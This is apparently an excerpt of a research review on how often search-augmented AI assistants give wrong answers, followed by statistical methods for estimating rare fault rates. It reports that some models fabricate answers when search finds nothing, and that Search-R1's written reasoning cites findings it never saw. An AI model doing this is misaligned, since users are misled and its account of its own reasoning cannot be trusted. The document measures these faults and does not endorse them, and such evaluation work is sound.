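The researchers ran 557 questions twice over a fixed collection of Wikipedia passages, first with the collection intact and then with every passage that could supply the answer removed, so that the desired reply was "unknown". In the second run, the ordinary tool still returned five passages, none of which contained the answer, much as a search engine does when a query falls into a data void.

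With that ordinary tool, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on average declined to answer 24% of the unanswerable questions and answered 65% wrongly. When the tool returned a short refusal instead, they declined 84% and answered 11% wrongly. The string matching used to grade answers missed some valid ones, so the true rates of wrong answers are probably lower, but the comparison holds.

Other agents rarely declined to answer. Search-R1, which was trained to search using rewards for exact answers, declined fewer than 1% of the questions even after a refusal. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its written reasoning included a finding it had never seen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory, declining about 3% of the questions and getting 39% right with no supporting passage.

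The models answered that well from memory partly because the questions came from older public collections, which gave the models years of text to learn from. On Kale's recently changed facts, answers without a search were always wrong.

The wording of the tool's refusal also affected how often the model declined to answer. In one question set, Haiku 4.5 declined 16% of the unanswerable questions with the ordinary tool, 25% when the tool returned a bare error code, and 34% when it returned an explanation. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised the share to 70%. Placing a low-confidence warning above the usual passages had almost no effect (18%).

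### Unanswerable questions and false premises

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones, matching "How many eggs do tigers lay?", for example, with a question about how many cubs a tiger has. The study gave 1,188 questions to nine models, with and without a search tool. In the main test, the tool covered Wikipedia.

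Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the models appropriately declined or pointed out the problem about 54% of the time without search and 48% with it. Nearly two thirds of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search therefore made most of the models only slightly worse at handling unanswerable questions, but they mishandled about half of these questions with or without it.

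Whether a question is unanswerable can depend on the definition. Xie and colleagues count "What is the capital of Georgia?" as unanswerable because Georgia could be the country or the state. A model fails their test if it answers Tbilisi or Atlanta without asking which Georgia the user means, whereas in the test on capitals, Tbilisi was right and Atlanta was wrong.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of false premises in commercial assistants. They wrote multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports in February 2026 and gave them to six models with web search. For four of the models, they also altered questions from the US and Canada service to include a false detail. One article described the nine people who had died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked about the six survivors,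 and its options included the description of the dead and a statement that there was not enough information to answer.

Grok 4 got 96% of the original questions right and 70% of the altered ones. GPT-5's score fell from 88% to 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing among six options. Each model answered only 100 altered questions, so these figures are imprecise, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. Suzgun and colleagues describe the altered questions as tests of the models' limits, not a measure of everyday behavior. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.

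People also type questions with false premises outside experiments. Grossman and colleagues found "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" among Google's trending searches hours before the boxing match. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, supported that claim.

A wrong suggestion from the user doesn't always lower accuracy much. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that a wrong hint changed accuracy from 29% to 26% for an agent based on Qwen3.5, and from 13% to 19% for one based on Nemotron. A correct hint raised the two to 46% and 34%. Both agents failed on most of the questions without a hint, so there were few correct answers for a wrong hint to change. A model can also check and discard a hint more easily than it can answer a question that assumes something false.

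### How the test format changes the answer

In the altered news questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the false detail 78% of the time but chose the right option only 46% of the time. In at least 32 of the 100 questions, it noticed the false detail but got no credit because it didn't choose the right option. In an ordinary conversation, it might have told the user about the false detail, which would have been much more useful than a wrong multiple-choice answer.

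Multiple choice can also raise models' measured accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without answer options on the same day, collecting 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 70 to 71% without them. Few people give a search assistant five possible answers, so the lower figure is closer to everyday use.

Walters and colleagues found almost by accident that the required answer format affected the model's verdicts. In most of their prompts, they asked the model to end with its verdict on a fixed line, so that software could grade the reply. For a claim, the possible verdicts were accurate, inaccurate or impossible to verify. In a separate check without search, this requirement reduced the share of false claims that Luna endorsed by 17.5 percentage points compared with ordinary prose.

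Having to give a verdict may make the model consider the claim more carefully, and the line asking for one also reminds the model that it can decline. Ordinary users don't add such a line, so Luna's failure rates with live search probably underestimate those in everyday use, as the researchers acknowledge. But adding 17.5 points to those rates would be wrong, because nobody measured the line's effect with search switched on.

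A required format can have the opposite effect if it doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. *PhantomFill* (2026) reports that asking for answers in a form instead of free text raised the rate of invented answers from 2% to 100% for fields that had no true answer. A developer who asks an assistant to fill in a table could see far more invented facts than someone who asks the same questions in a chat.

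### Rare subjects

Models tend to do worse on subjects that few people look up. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) reports on a system that answers questions about images by retrieving Wikipedia material. The system answered 74.3% of questions correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, but 41.2% when it had fewer than 100. In 26% of the 1,200 failures the researchers examined, the subject wasn't in the collection the system searched, so a better search method could not have found it.

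Even if the material exists, the search step may miss it. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) argues that some search methods are themselves weaker on rare names, because they work best for names that were common in their training. Still, in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which tested longer answers about rivers, disasters and cars, adding Wikipedia results made two open-weight models more accurate on rare subjects in English.

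AI models seem to have more trouble with questions about obscure real things than about things that don't exist. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models on little-known artworks and papers and on invented ones, and the models were more likely to decline when the item was invented. The paper suggests that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training data, enough to prompt an answer but not a correct one. Someone who tests an assistant by asking about an imaginary painting may therefore trust it too much when asking about a real but obscure one.

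None of these experiments used an ordinary web assistant. The news test by Suzgun and colleagues did use commercial models with live search, and it found a related gap in accuracy, which was 79% on questions from BBC Hindi and 89 to 91% on those from the other five services. In one case, the Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English sources gave 10 to 12%, and models repeated the English figure. The questions were sent from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely than they would be for someone in Delhi.

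### Misspelt and reworded questions

In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions without changing their meaning and gave them to research systems that search Wikipedia when they need to. On one set of multi-step questions, the accuracy of a system based on the model QwQ-32B fell from 63.4% to 50.6% when the questions contained misspellings.

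Software had added the misspellings, and some were much worse than most people's typing. One question began "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme". *PQR* (2026), which describes a program that generates shoppers' questions to make assistants fail, reports that typos alone often don't cause errors in current models.

Ordinary rewording may matter just as much. When Jang and colleagues used a different search method, the same system correctly answered 59.2% of the original questions, 45.8% of the misspelt ones and 43.4% of those that people had reworded. The reworded set covered fewer questions, so the difference between the last two figures means little.

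Small edits to a query also change which sources AI Overviews cite. Grossman and colleagues changed "what is" to "what's", abbreviated a word, or added or removed a question mark. They scored the overlap between cited sources from 0 (none) to 1 (identical lists), giving more weight to the top results. Two runs of the same query scored 0.69, while the original and edited queries scored 0.49. For ordinary Google results, the scores were 0.86 and 0.74. The researchers didn't grade the answers, and different sources can support the same correct answer.

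### From an experiment to everyday use

An experiment gives the error rate under each condition. The overall error rate is the average of these rates, weighted by each condition's share of real queries.

Misspelling is one of the few conditions for which someone has estimated the share. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports that about 16% of the queries people typed contained spelling errors. Using the error rates from the QwQ-32B experiment, 36.6% without misspellings and 49.4% with them, the overall rate would be

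0.84 × 36.6% + 0.16 × 49.4% = 38.6%

Misspelling makes a large difference to the questions it affects but raises the overall rate by only two percentage points. That figure is probably an overestimate, since real typos are usually milder than the ones in the experiment.

Nobody has a comparable share for false premises. The table applies the same calculation to the news questions, using error rates of 12% and 81% for GPT-5 and 4% and 30% for Grok 4.

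| Share of questions with a false detail | GPT-5, overall error rate | Grok 4, overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 4% |
| 1% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25.8% | 9.2% |

If one question in 100 has a false premise, the fall in accuracy from 88% to 19% hardly affects the overall error rate. If about one in eight does, false premises cause half of all errors for either model. If one in five does, GPT-5's overall error rate more than doubles. Testing more altered questions would give a more precise estimate of the 81% error rate on them, but would not show how often users' questions contain false premises.

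Someone could estimate the share of real queries with false premises by reading a sample, but they would have to count only the kind of false premise used in the experiment. The prompts in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) range from neutral questions, such as "Is it true that…?", to demands for text that presents a false claim as fact. Counting all of these would give a large share, but the 81% applies only to questions with a subtle false detail about recent news.

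These experiments also don't establish how common most of the other conditions are in everyday use, such as questions about a fact that has changed since the model's training or questions with no answer in the search index. Luna's 53.6% is a measured share, but only of the researchers' own prompts. Conditions can also overlap. A misspelt question may concern a rare subject, and the two conditions together could cause more or fewer errors than their separate effects suggest. Even with just those two, the calculation needs a share and an error rate for each of four combinations (neither condition, each one alone, and both), but the experiments here varied the conditions separately.

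## How a sound study would measure the frequency

A random sample of real queries would show how often the conditions tested in experiments arise in everyday use. Most of the statistical methods for analyzing such a sample are decades old, so the harder parts are getting the queries and judging the answers.

### Fix the fault and the unit

Before collecting any data, the researchers write down what they will count as an unusual answer, using one answer to one query as the unit. They also need to decide how to classify borderline cases, such as a refusal to give a swimming pool's opening hours.

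Two people then grade the same trial answers separately. When faults are rare, raw agreement flatters them, because two people who each flag 3% of answers at random will agree on 94%. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on 97% of answers gives a κ of only about 0.48. Two annotators who relabeled claims for Xu and colleagues reached a κ of 0.94. A low κ usually means the definition is vague. The researchers should fix the definition before the main study, because rewriting it afterwards lets them choose the result.

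### Draw the queries

The best source is the search histories of people who have agreed to share them. Researchers recruit people at random, for example by home address as Pew does, and each participant installs a browser extension that saves every query and its answer. They then draw queries at random from the pooled record, so a query that people typed a thousand times is a thousand times as likely to enter the sample as one typed once. Searches without an AI answer stay in the record because they count toward the total when researchers calculate a rate per search.

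Pooling queries from all users gives heavy users more influence than light ones, which is right for measuring the rate per answer. To describe the typical user, the researchers should sample users first and then take the same number of queries from each.

The need for consent is the main weakness, because people who decline may search for different things and participants must be able to delete embarrassing entries. If participants delete 10% of their health queries and 1% of the rest, the researchers can give each remaining health query about a tenth more weight. This assumes that the deleted queries would have got similar answers to the remaining ones, which is doubtful for the most private queries. If the sample's queries are much longer than the public's, or are phrased as questions much more often, the sample has probably missed part of the traffic.

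### Mark the unfamiliar queries

To compare familiar with unfamiliar queries, the researchers need a score for unfamiliarity. A common one starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every embedding to length 1 and measure how far a new item lies from the kth closest item in a reference set:

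d(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The score d(x) is the distance from z, the embedding of the new query x, to z₍ₖ₎, the embedding of the kth closest query in a reference log. If d(x) exceeds a threshold λ, the query counts as unfamiliar. To set λ, the researchers compute the same distance for every query in the log, excluding its match with itself, and take the 95th percentile. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes this procedure for any chosen percentage.

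If researchers set the threshold so that 5% of the queries in the log exceed it, about 5% of similar traffic will count as unfamiliar. A report that "5% of queries were unfamiliar" may therefore only reflect their choice of threshold. An increase from 5% of last year's queries to 9% of this month's, measured against the same threshold, would be a finding.

An input's distance from the known data is only a proxy for whether it is out of distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image model on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the model to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so its embeddings of the two animals overlapped. A distance score achieved only 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Feature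 Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports more generally that distance easily catches inputs far from the known data but misses new ones close to it.

Many search queries closely resemble others that are easier to answer correctly. A question about the six survivors of an avalanche is very similar to one about its nine dead, but only the first has a false premise. "Who is the CEO of PayPal?" is worded the same before and after the company changes its chief executive, although the correct answer changes. The question about a cuckoo clock on a houseboat, by contrast, is unlike most queries but easy to answer.

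The reference log is also a proxy, because outsiders don't have the queries that Google used for tuning. If they substitute a public log from 2020, newer queries will seem unfamiliar even if Google has tested them thoroughly. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) compares queries with a system's document collection instead of a query log. That is a better way to find questions the collection can't answer, but the web has no fixed collection to compare them with.

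If two reasonable embedding models flag very different queries, or nearly all the flagged queries are just long or in another language, the score is a poor measure of unfamiliarity. A bad score makes the estimated overall rate of unusual answers less precise, but it doesn't bias the estimate as long as the researchers know what share of traffic falls on each side of the threshold, sample at random within each side, and weight the results by those shares.

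### Estimate how many queries are new

A simpler measure is the share of queries that have not appeared before. Alan Turing worked out an estimator for such shares while breaking the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. In a random sample of n queries of which N₁ occur exactly once,

chance that the next query is new ≈ N₁ / n

To see why, treat each query in turn as if it had arrived last. It would have been new at that point only if it occurs nowhere else in the sample, so the share of such queries estimates the chance that the next one will be new. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compare several 95% intervals. With N₂ for the number of distinct queries that occur exactly twice, the one that suits large samples is

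N₁/n ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n

Suppose a sample of 10,000 queries contains 6,200 that occur once and 600 that occur twice. The chance that the next query is new to the sample is then 62%, give or take 1.7 points. This share falls as the sample grows, so it depends on the sample's size as well as on what people ask. John Mueller's figure of 15% new queries, reported by Search Engine Journal, is consistent with it because Google compares each query with an enormous history, while the researchers compare it with only 10,000.

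The estimate also assumes independent draws. If someone types the same query three times in a minute, the query looks less rare than it is, so it is safer to keep one copy of each query per person. Even with independent draws, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator of the unseen share has a reliably small error relative to the share's true size for every possible distribution.

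New wording is a weak sign that a query's subject is unfamiliar. "Millbrook pool open Labor Day 2026" would count as new, though pool hours are a familiar subject. The estimator is more useful when applied to kinds of fault. Suppose the researchers sort 100 unusual answers by kind of fault, and find 12 kinds with one example each and five with two. About 12% of further unusual answers from the same mix of queries, give or take nine points, would then have a kind of fault not yet on the list. If that share is still high at the end of a study, the study's list of faults is far from complete.

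### Collect the answers

The extension has already saved the answer the participant saw, which is the best evidence. Researchers who have only the queries must send them to the live product in the user's exact words, as soon as possible, and record the date, the location and any version number. Xu and colleagues' software typed each query one character at a time with random pauses and clicked "Show more" to get the full overview. If Google required proof that a person was searching, the software restarted, up to 20 times.

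A study can safely retry a blocked search, but retrying because no AI answer appeared can make AI answers seem more common than they are. Webb reports that when a search produced no overview, Oumi's software waited a minute and tried several more times. If Google shows an overview for a query half the time, four attempts will produce at least one 94% of the time. Google is fairly consistent about whether it shows an overview, so this may affect few queries. Still, a study of what users see should record the first completed search, even if it shows no overview.

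Missing answers are a bigger problem when unusual answers are rare. Suppose researchers fail to save 60 of 2,000 answers and find 20 unusual ones among the rest. The rate is 1% if none of the missing answers were unusual and 4% if they all were. When there are more missing answers than unusual ones, researchers need to find out why the answers are missing.

As with Full Fact's daily questions, repeating queries helps explain faults but adds little to estimating how often they occur. A reasonable compromise is to ask every query once and repeat a random tenth of them several times within an hour and again a week later.

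A study that repeats queries should report the percentage of answers that fail, not the percentage of queries that fail at least once. The second figure grows with the number of repeats, so enough repetition can make almost any model look very bad. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models. When Phi-4 wrote its single most predictable answer to each, 1.0% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly varied answers to each, 27.1% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

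### Grade blind

Graders should see the query and the answer without knowing which product wrote it, whether it came from the old or new version, or whether the query counts as unfamiliar. Graders who expect odd answers to unfamiliar queries will find more of them. The researchers should also shuffle the answers and mix in some already known to be ordinary. If graders flag many of these ordinary answers, or flag more of them on Friday than on Monday, the counts partly reflect the graders rather than the answers.

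A language model can do most of the checking. Walters and colleagues collected more than 30,000 replies and used a language model where a simple program could not decide whether a citation was faithful. The model could pass a reply only by quoting supporting text from the archived page, and it could not fail one. People assigned every adverse label that needed judgment. This nearly eliminates the model's false alarms, but the model can still pass faulty replies, so the measured rate can be too low.

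Walters and colleagues also tested facts that had not changed. For qwen3-8b, the cited page contradicted the answer in 4.0% of those cases, compared with 9.4% in the main test, so the changed facts can't account for all of its bad citations. For the other configurations, the rate on unchanged facts was 0.5% or less.

### Correct for grading errors

Let θ be the true fault rate. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that the grader passes. The share of answers flagged is then

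p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of answers, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Nearly two thirds of the flags are false alarms, because almost all the answers are good.

For a rare fault, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on specificity. If it is 99% instead of 98%, the true rate is 2.2%. If it is 97%, the grader would flag 3% of answers even if none were faulty, and the estimate drops to zero. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. Written for faults, with N graded answers and human checks on m₁ answers known to be faulty and m₀ known to be good, it is approximately

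[ p(1 − p)/N + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

With 10,000 graded answers and 200 human checks each on good and faulty answers, the result is 1.1% give or take 2.2 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. Raising the checks on good answers to 3,000 reduces the margin to 0.7 points, while raising the checks on faulty ones barely changes it. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot with ten answers of each type to decide where further checks will help most.

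When faults are rare, checking the grader's verdicts directly usually takes less work. Suppose the grader flags 300 of the 10,000 answers. People check all 300 and confirm 102 faults, then check a random 1,000 of the 9,700 that passed and find one more. Scaled up to all 9,700, that one fault becomes about ten, so the estimated total is 112, again 1.1%. The exact interval for one fault in 1,000 corresponds to between zero and 54 missed faults, which puts the rate in these 10,000 answers between 1.0% and 1.6%. This method takes 1,300 checks and needs no separate estimate of the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

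### Combine many model grades with a few human ones

Another way to use both kinds of grade is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for any machine-learning system that makes cheap but imperfect predictions. A model grades a large set of N answers. People also grade a small random set of n answers, and the difference between the two kinds of grade on that small set corrects the model's overall rate:

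estimate = model's rate on the large set − (model's rate − human rate on the small set)

The 95% interval is this estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²_diff/n + σ²_model/N), where σ²_diff is the variance of the difference between the model's grade and the human grade, and σ²_model is the variance of the model's grades. If the two grades rarely differ, σ²_diff is small, and the study needs fewer human grades to reach a given precision.

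That condition often fails for rare faults. Suppose a model flags 3.1% of 50,000 answers. In a random sample of 2,000 of the 50,000, it flags 60. People checking the same sample find 23 faults, 20 of which the model flagged. The model has therefore made 43 mistakes (40 false alarms and three misses), nearly twice the number of faults.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 1.15% | ±0.47 |
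| Prediction-powered inference | 1.25% | ±0.66 |
| The same with PPI++ weighting | 1.18% | ±0.40 |

Adding 50,000 model grades has made the estimate less precise than the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's contribution by a factor λ, calculated from the data. Here λ is about a third, and the gain equals having nearly 40% more human grades. Even the unweighted method would cut the margin of error by nearly half with the same grader if the fault affected 30% of answers. Combining model and human grades therefore works well for counting common faults, such as unsupported claims, but much less well for rare ones, such as the advice to eat rocks.

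### What to publish

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends stating whether a rate is raw or corrected, how many human grades the correction used, how accurate the grader was, and which sources of random error the interval covers. An interval that accounts only for the choice of queries will be too narrow if the correction relies on 200 human grades. A study of search assistants should also publish its dates, the number of missing answers, and separate counts for familiar and unfamiliar queries, so that others can weight them differently. If the grader is poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the formula that gives the most attractive number.

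### One study, worked through

Suppose unfamiliar queries make up 5% of traffic. To see enough of them, the researchers sample 1,000 queries of each type.

| Queries | Share of traffic | Sampled | Unusual answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 5% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The raw rate is 105 in 2,000, or 5.25%. It describes a world in which half of all queries are unfamiliar. The correct calculation weights each rate by its share of traffic:

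0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.98%

The estimate's standard error is the square root of the sum of w²r(1 − r)/n over the two groups, where w is the share of traffic, r the rate and n the number sampled. This gives a 95% margin of ±0.43 percentage points. A person who makes 20 queries a week would get an unusual answer about once every five weeks, with a range from under four weeks to about nine. Because the familiar group has only five faults, the interval should be lopsided, and a calculation with exact limits gives about 0.6% to 1.6%.

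The next table compares this design with two others that also use 2,000 answers, assuming the same underlying rates.

| Design | Margin on the overall rate, in points | Margin on the rate for unfamiliar queries, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar, 1,000 unfamiliar | ±0.43 | ±1.9 |
| 2,000 drawn at random | ±0.43 | ±5.9 |
| 1,630 familiar, 370 unfamiliar | ±0.36 | ±3.1 |

Oversampling unfamiliar queries gave a much better estimate for those queries and 105 unusual answers to study instead of about 20. It did not improve the estimate of the overall rate, because 95% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the familiar queries, where the estimate depends on those five faults. To estimate the overall rate most precisely, the researchers should have drawn about four fifths of the sample from familiar queries.

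Those five faults also account for nearly half of the weighted rate. A grader with a specificity of 99.5% would wrongly flag five in every 1,000 good answers, so all five faults could be false alarms. A person should check each one by hand.

The result also depends on the 5% share of unfamiliar queries. If that share were 10%, the overall rate would be 1.45%. The rate also varies widely between people. If 30% of someone's queries were unfamiliar, their rate would be 3.35%, and they would get an unusual answer about every ten days.

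### Users who contribute many queries

The margin of 0.43 points holds only if the 2,000 queries are independent. If they come from 200 people with ten queries each, some people will contribute several faults, perhaps because they keep asking about one obscure hobby. With a correlation of 0.05 between answers to the same person, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the margin becomes 0.51 points. If 20 people contributed 100 queries each, the same correlation would raise the margin to about 1.04 points, which is more than the rate.

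Recruiting more people is the best remedy. The researchers can also use a bootstrap, in which they draw a random sample of *users* from the original one, with repeats allowed, recalculate the rate, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those rates is the confidence interval. If it is much wider than the interval from resampling single queries, a few people are driving the result.

### Before and after an update

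A trend is hard to measure because the product, the queries and the web can all change at the same time. In the worked study, if unfamiliar queries rose from 5% to 8% of traffic, the overall rate would rise from 0.98% to 1.26% even if the assistant stayed the same. Publishing separate rates for unfamiliar queries and all other queries would show that the increase came from the mix of queries.

Putting the same queries to both versions removes that problem and improves precision. Suppose 2,000 queries produce 40 wrong answers before an update and 30 after it, with 25 queries wrong both times. The update fixed 15 and broke five. The drop is 0.5 points, and the margin is

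1.96 × √(15 + 5 − 10²/2,000) / 2,000 = 0.44 points

Two separate samples with the same rates would have a margin of 0.81 points, too wide to rule out no change. But a fixed set of queries becomes outdated and may leak into training data, so the researchers should add a fresh random sample each round. If the old version is still running, they should query it and the new version on the same day.

The grader can also distort the measured trend, even if the same model grades both versions. Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but when another model graded the answers, it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of the grader's accuracy widened this false gap to 33 points, with an interval that firmly excluded zero.

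The shared correction failed because the grader was much better at judging one model than the other. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect grader, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3. The correction divides by this score, so low scores magnify any difference in the grader's accuracy between models. PPI++ with separate human grades for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 15 points, which is three times too large. A company that replaces its model therefore needs human grades of the new model's answers, though the estimate may still be wrong if the grader is poor.

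### Very rare faults

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers without a single fault, by the rule of three. A person would need 1,000 hours to grade them at two minutes each, and if the grader misses half of all faults, the study needs twice as many answers. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 50% requires about 15 faults, which means collecting about 150,000 answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as out of reach for ordinary sampling.

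These rates still affect widely used products. If a product handles a million queries a day, a fault that occurs in one query per million will happen once a day on average.

Importance sampling reduces the cost by making the fault common on purpose and then correcting for that. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it misbehaves more often. They take the difference between its average internal activity on unsafe and on safe examples, and add a multiple of that difference while it writes. They then sample k answers from the altered model and estimate the original model's fault rate as

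(1/k) × Σ hᵢ × p(answer i) / q(answer i)

where hᵢ is 1 if answer i has the fault and 0 if not, p is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and q is the altered model's. Suppose the original model invents a citation once in 10,000 answers to some prompt and the altered one does so once in five. In 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 have the fault. If each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, each counts as 1/2,000 of a fault, and the estimate is 0.05 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

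In tests on harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination, this method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It can fail if the altered model hardly ever produces some form of the fault that the original model does produce. Most samples then miss that form, and any example that does turn up gets an enormous weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. An estimate that depends on one or two answers out of hundreds is a clear warning, but if the missing form never turns up, the weights will look normal.

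In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) take a model that developers have trained to avoid a fault and reverse the effect of that training until the fault is common. They measure the rate there with up to about 1,000 graded answers, then extrapolate back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the model unchanged and sample more heavily from partly written answers that seem to be heading for the fault.

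All three depend on information from inside the model, so outsiders can't apply them to AI Overviews. They also estimate how often a model fails on given prompts. But Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to everyday use. A company could test a search assistant by freezing the retrieved pages and varying only the answer, but it would miss every fault that begins with a bad search.

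Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries instead. For each query in a small test, they measure the probability p that the model's answer has the fault. Even if no fault appears in a single round of answers, some queries have a higher p than others, and the highest values grow predictably as the set of queries gets larger. The method converts each p to a score,

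ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one query in n should exceed. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line still fits for rarer queries, −ln p falls by another third each time n increases tenfold, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a p of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

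Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests, written by a language model, for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. Some misses were large enough that the average error across the main tests was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

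A tenfold error is tolerable when deciding whether a fault will occur once a year or once an hour, but far too large for comparing two products. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries and that the line continues beyond the data. With only ten points, an unlucky test set can change the line's slope substantially. The method would probably miss a fault like the one with "disregard", because the answers to ordinary queries showed no sign that a few verbs would break the system.

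This method mostly saves work for companies, which can often read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. Outsiders could estimate p by asking the same query many times, but asking 1,000 queries 100 times each produces 100,000 answers, more than three times the 30,000 needed for the simple bound.

### A checklist for judging a published rate

- Look for the exact fault and the unit. "Wrong" may include a missing link, and a rate per claim will be far lower than a rate per answer.
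- Find out where the queries came from and whether common ones count more than rare ones. If the researchers chose hard queries on purpose, use the rates for each type and ignore the raw total.
- Check the product, the date and the version, and compare the number of missing answers with the number of faults.
- Compare the rate with the grader's false alarms. A 2% fault rate from a grader that wrongly flags 2% of good answers is consistent with no faults at all.
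- Count the faults as well as the answers. A rate based on ten faults could be about half or twice the true one, however many answers the study collected.
- See whether the interval allows for repeated queries, several queries from one person, and errors in grading.
- For a trend, ask whether both versions got the same queries, and whether people checked the grader separately on each.
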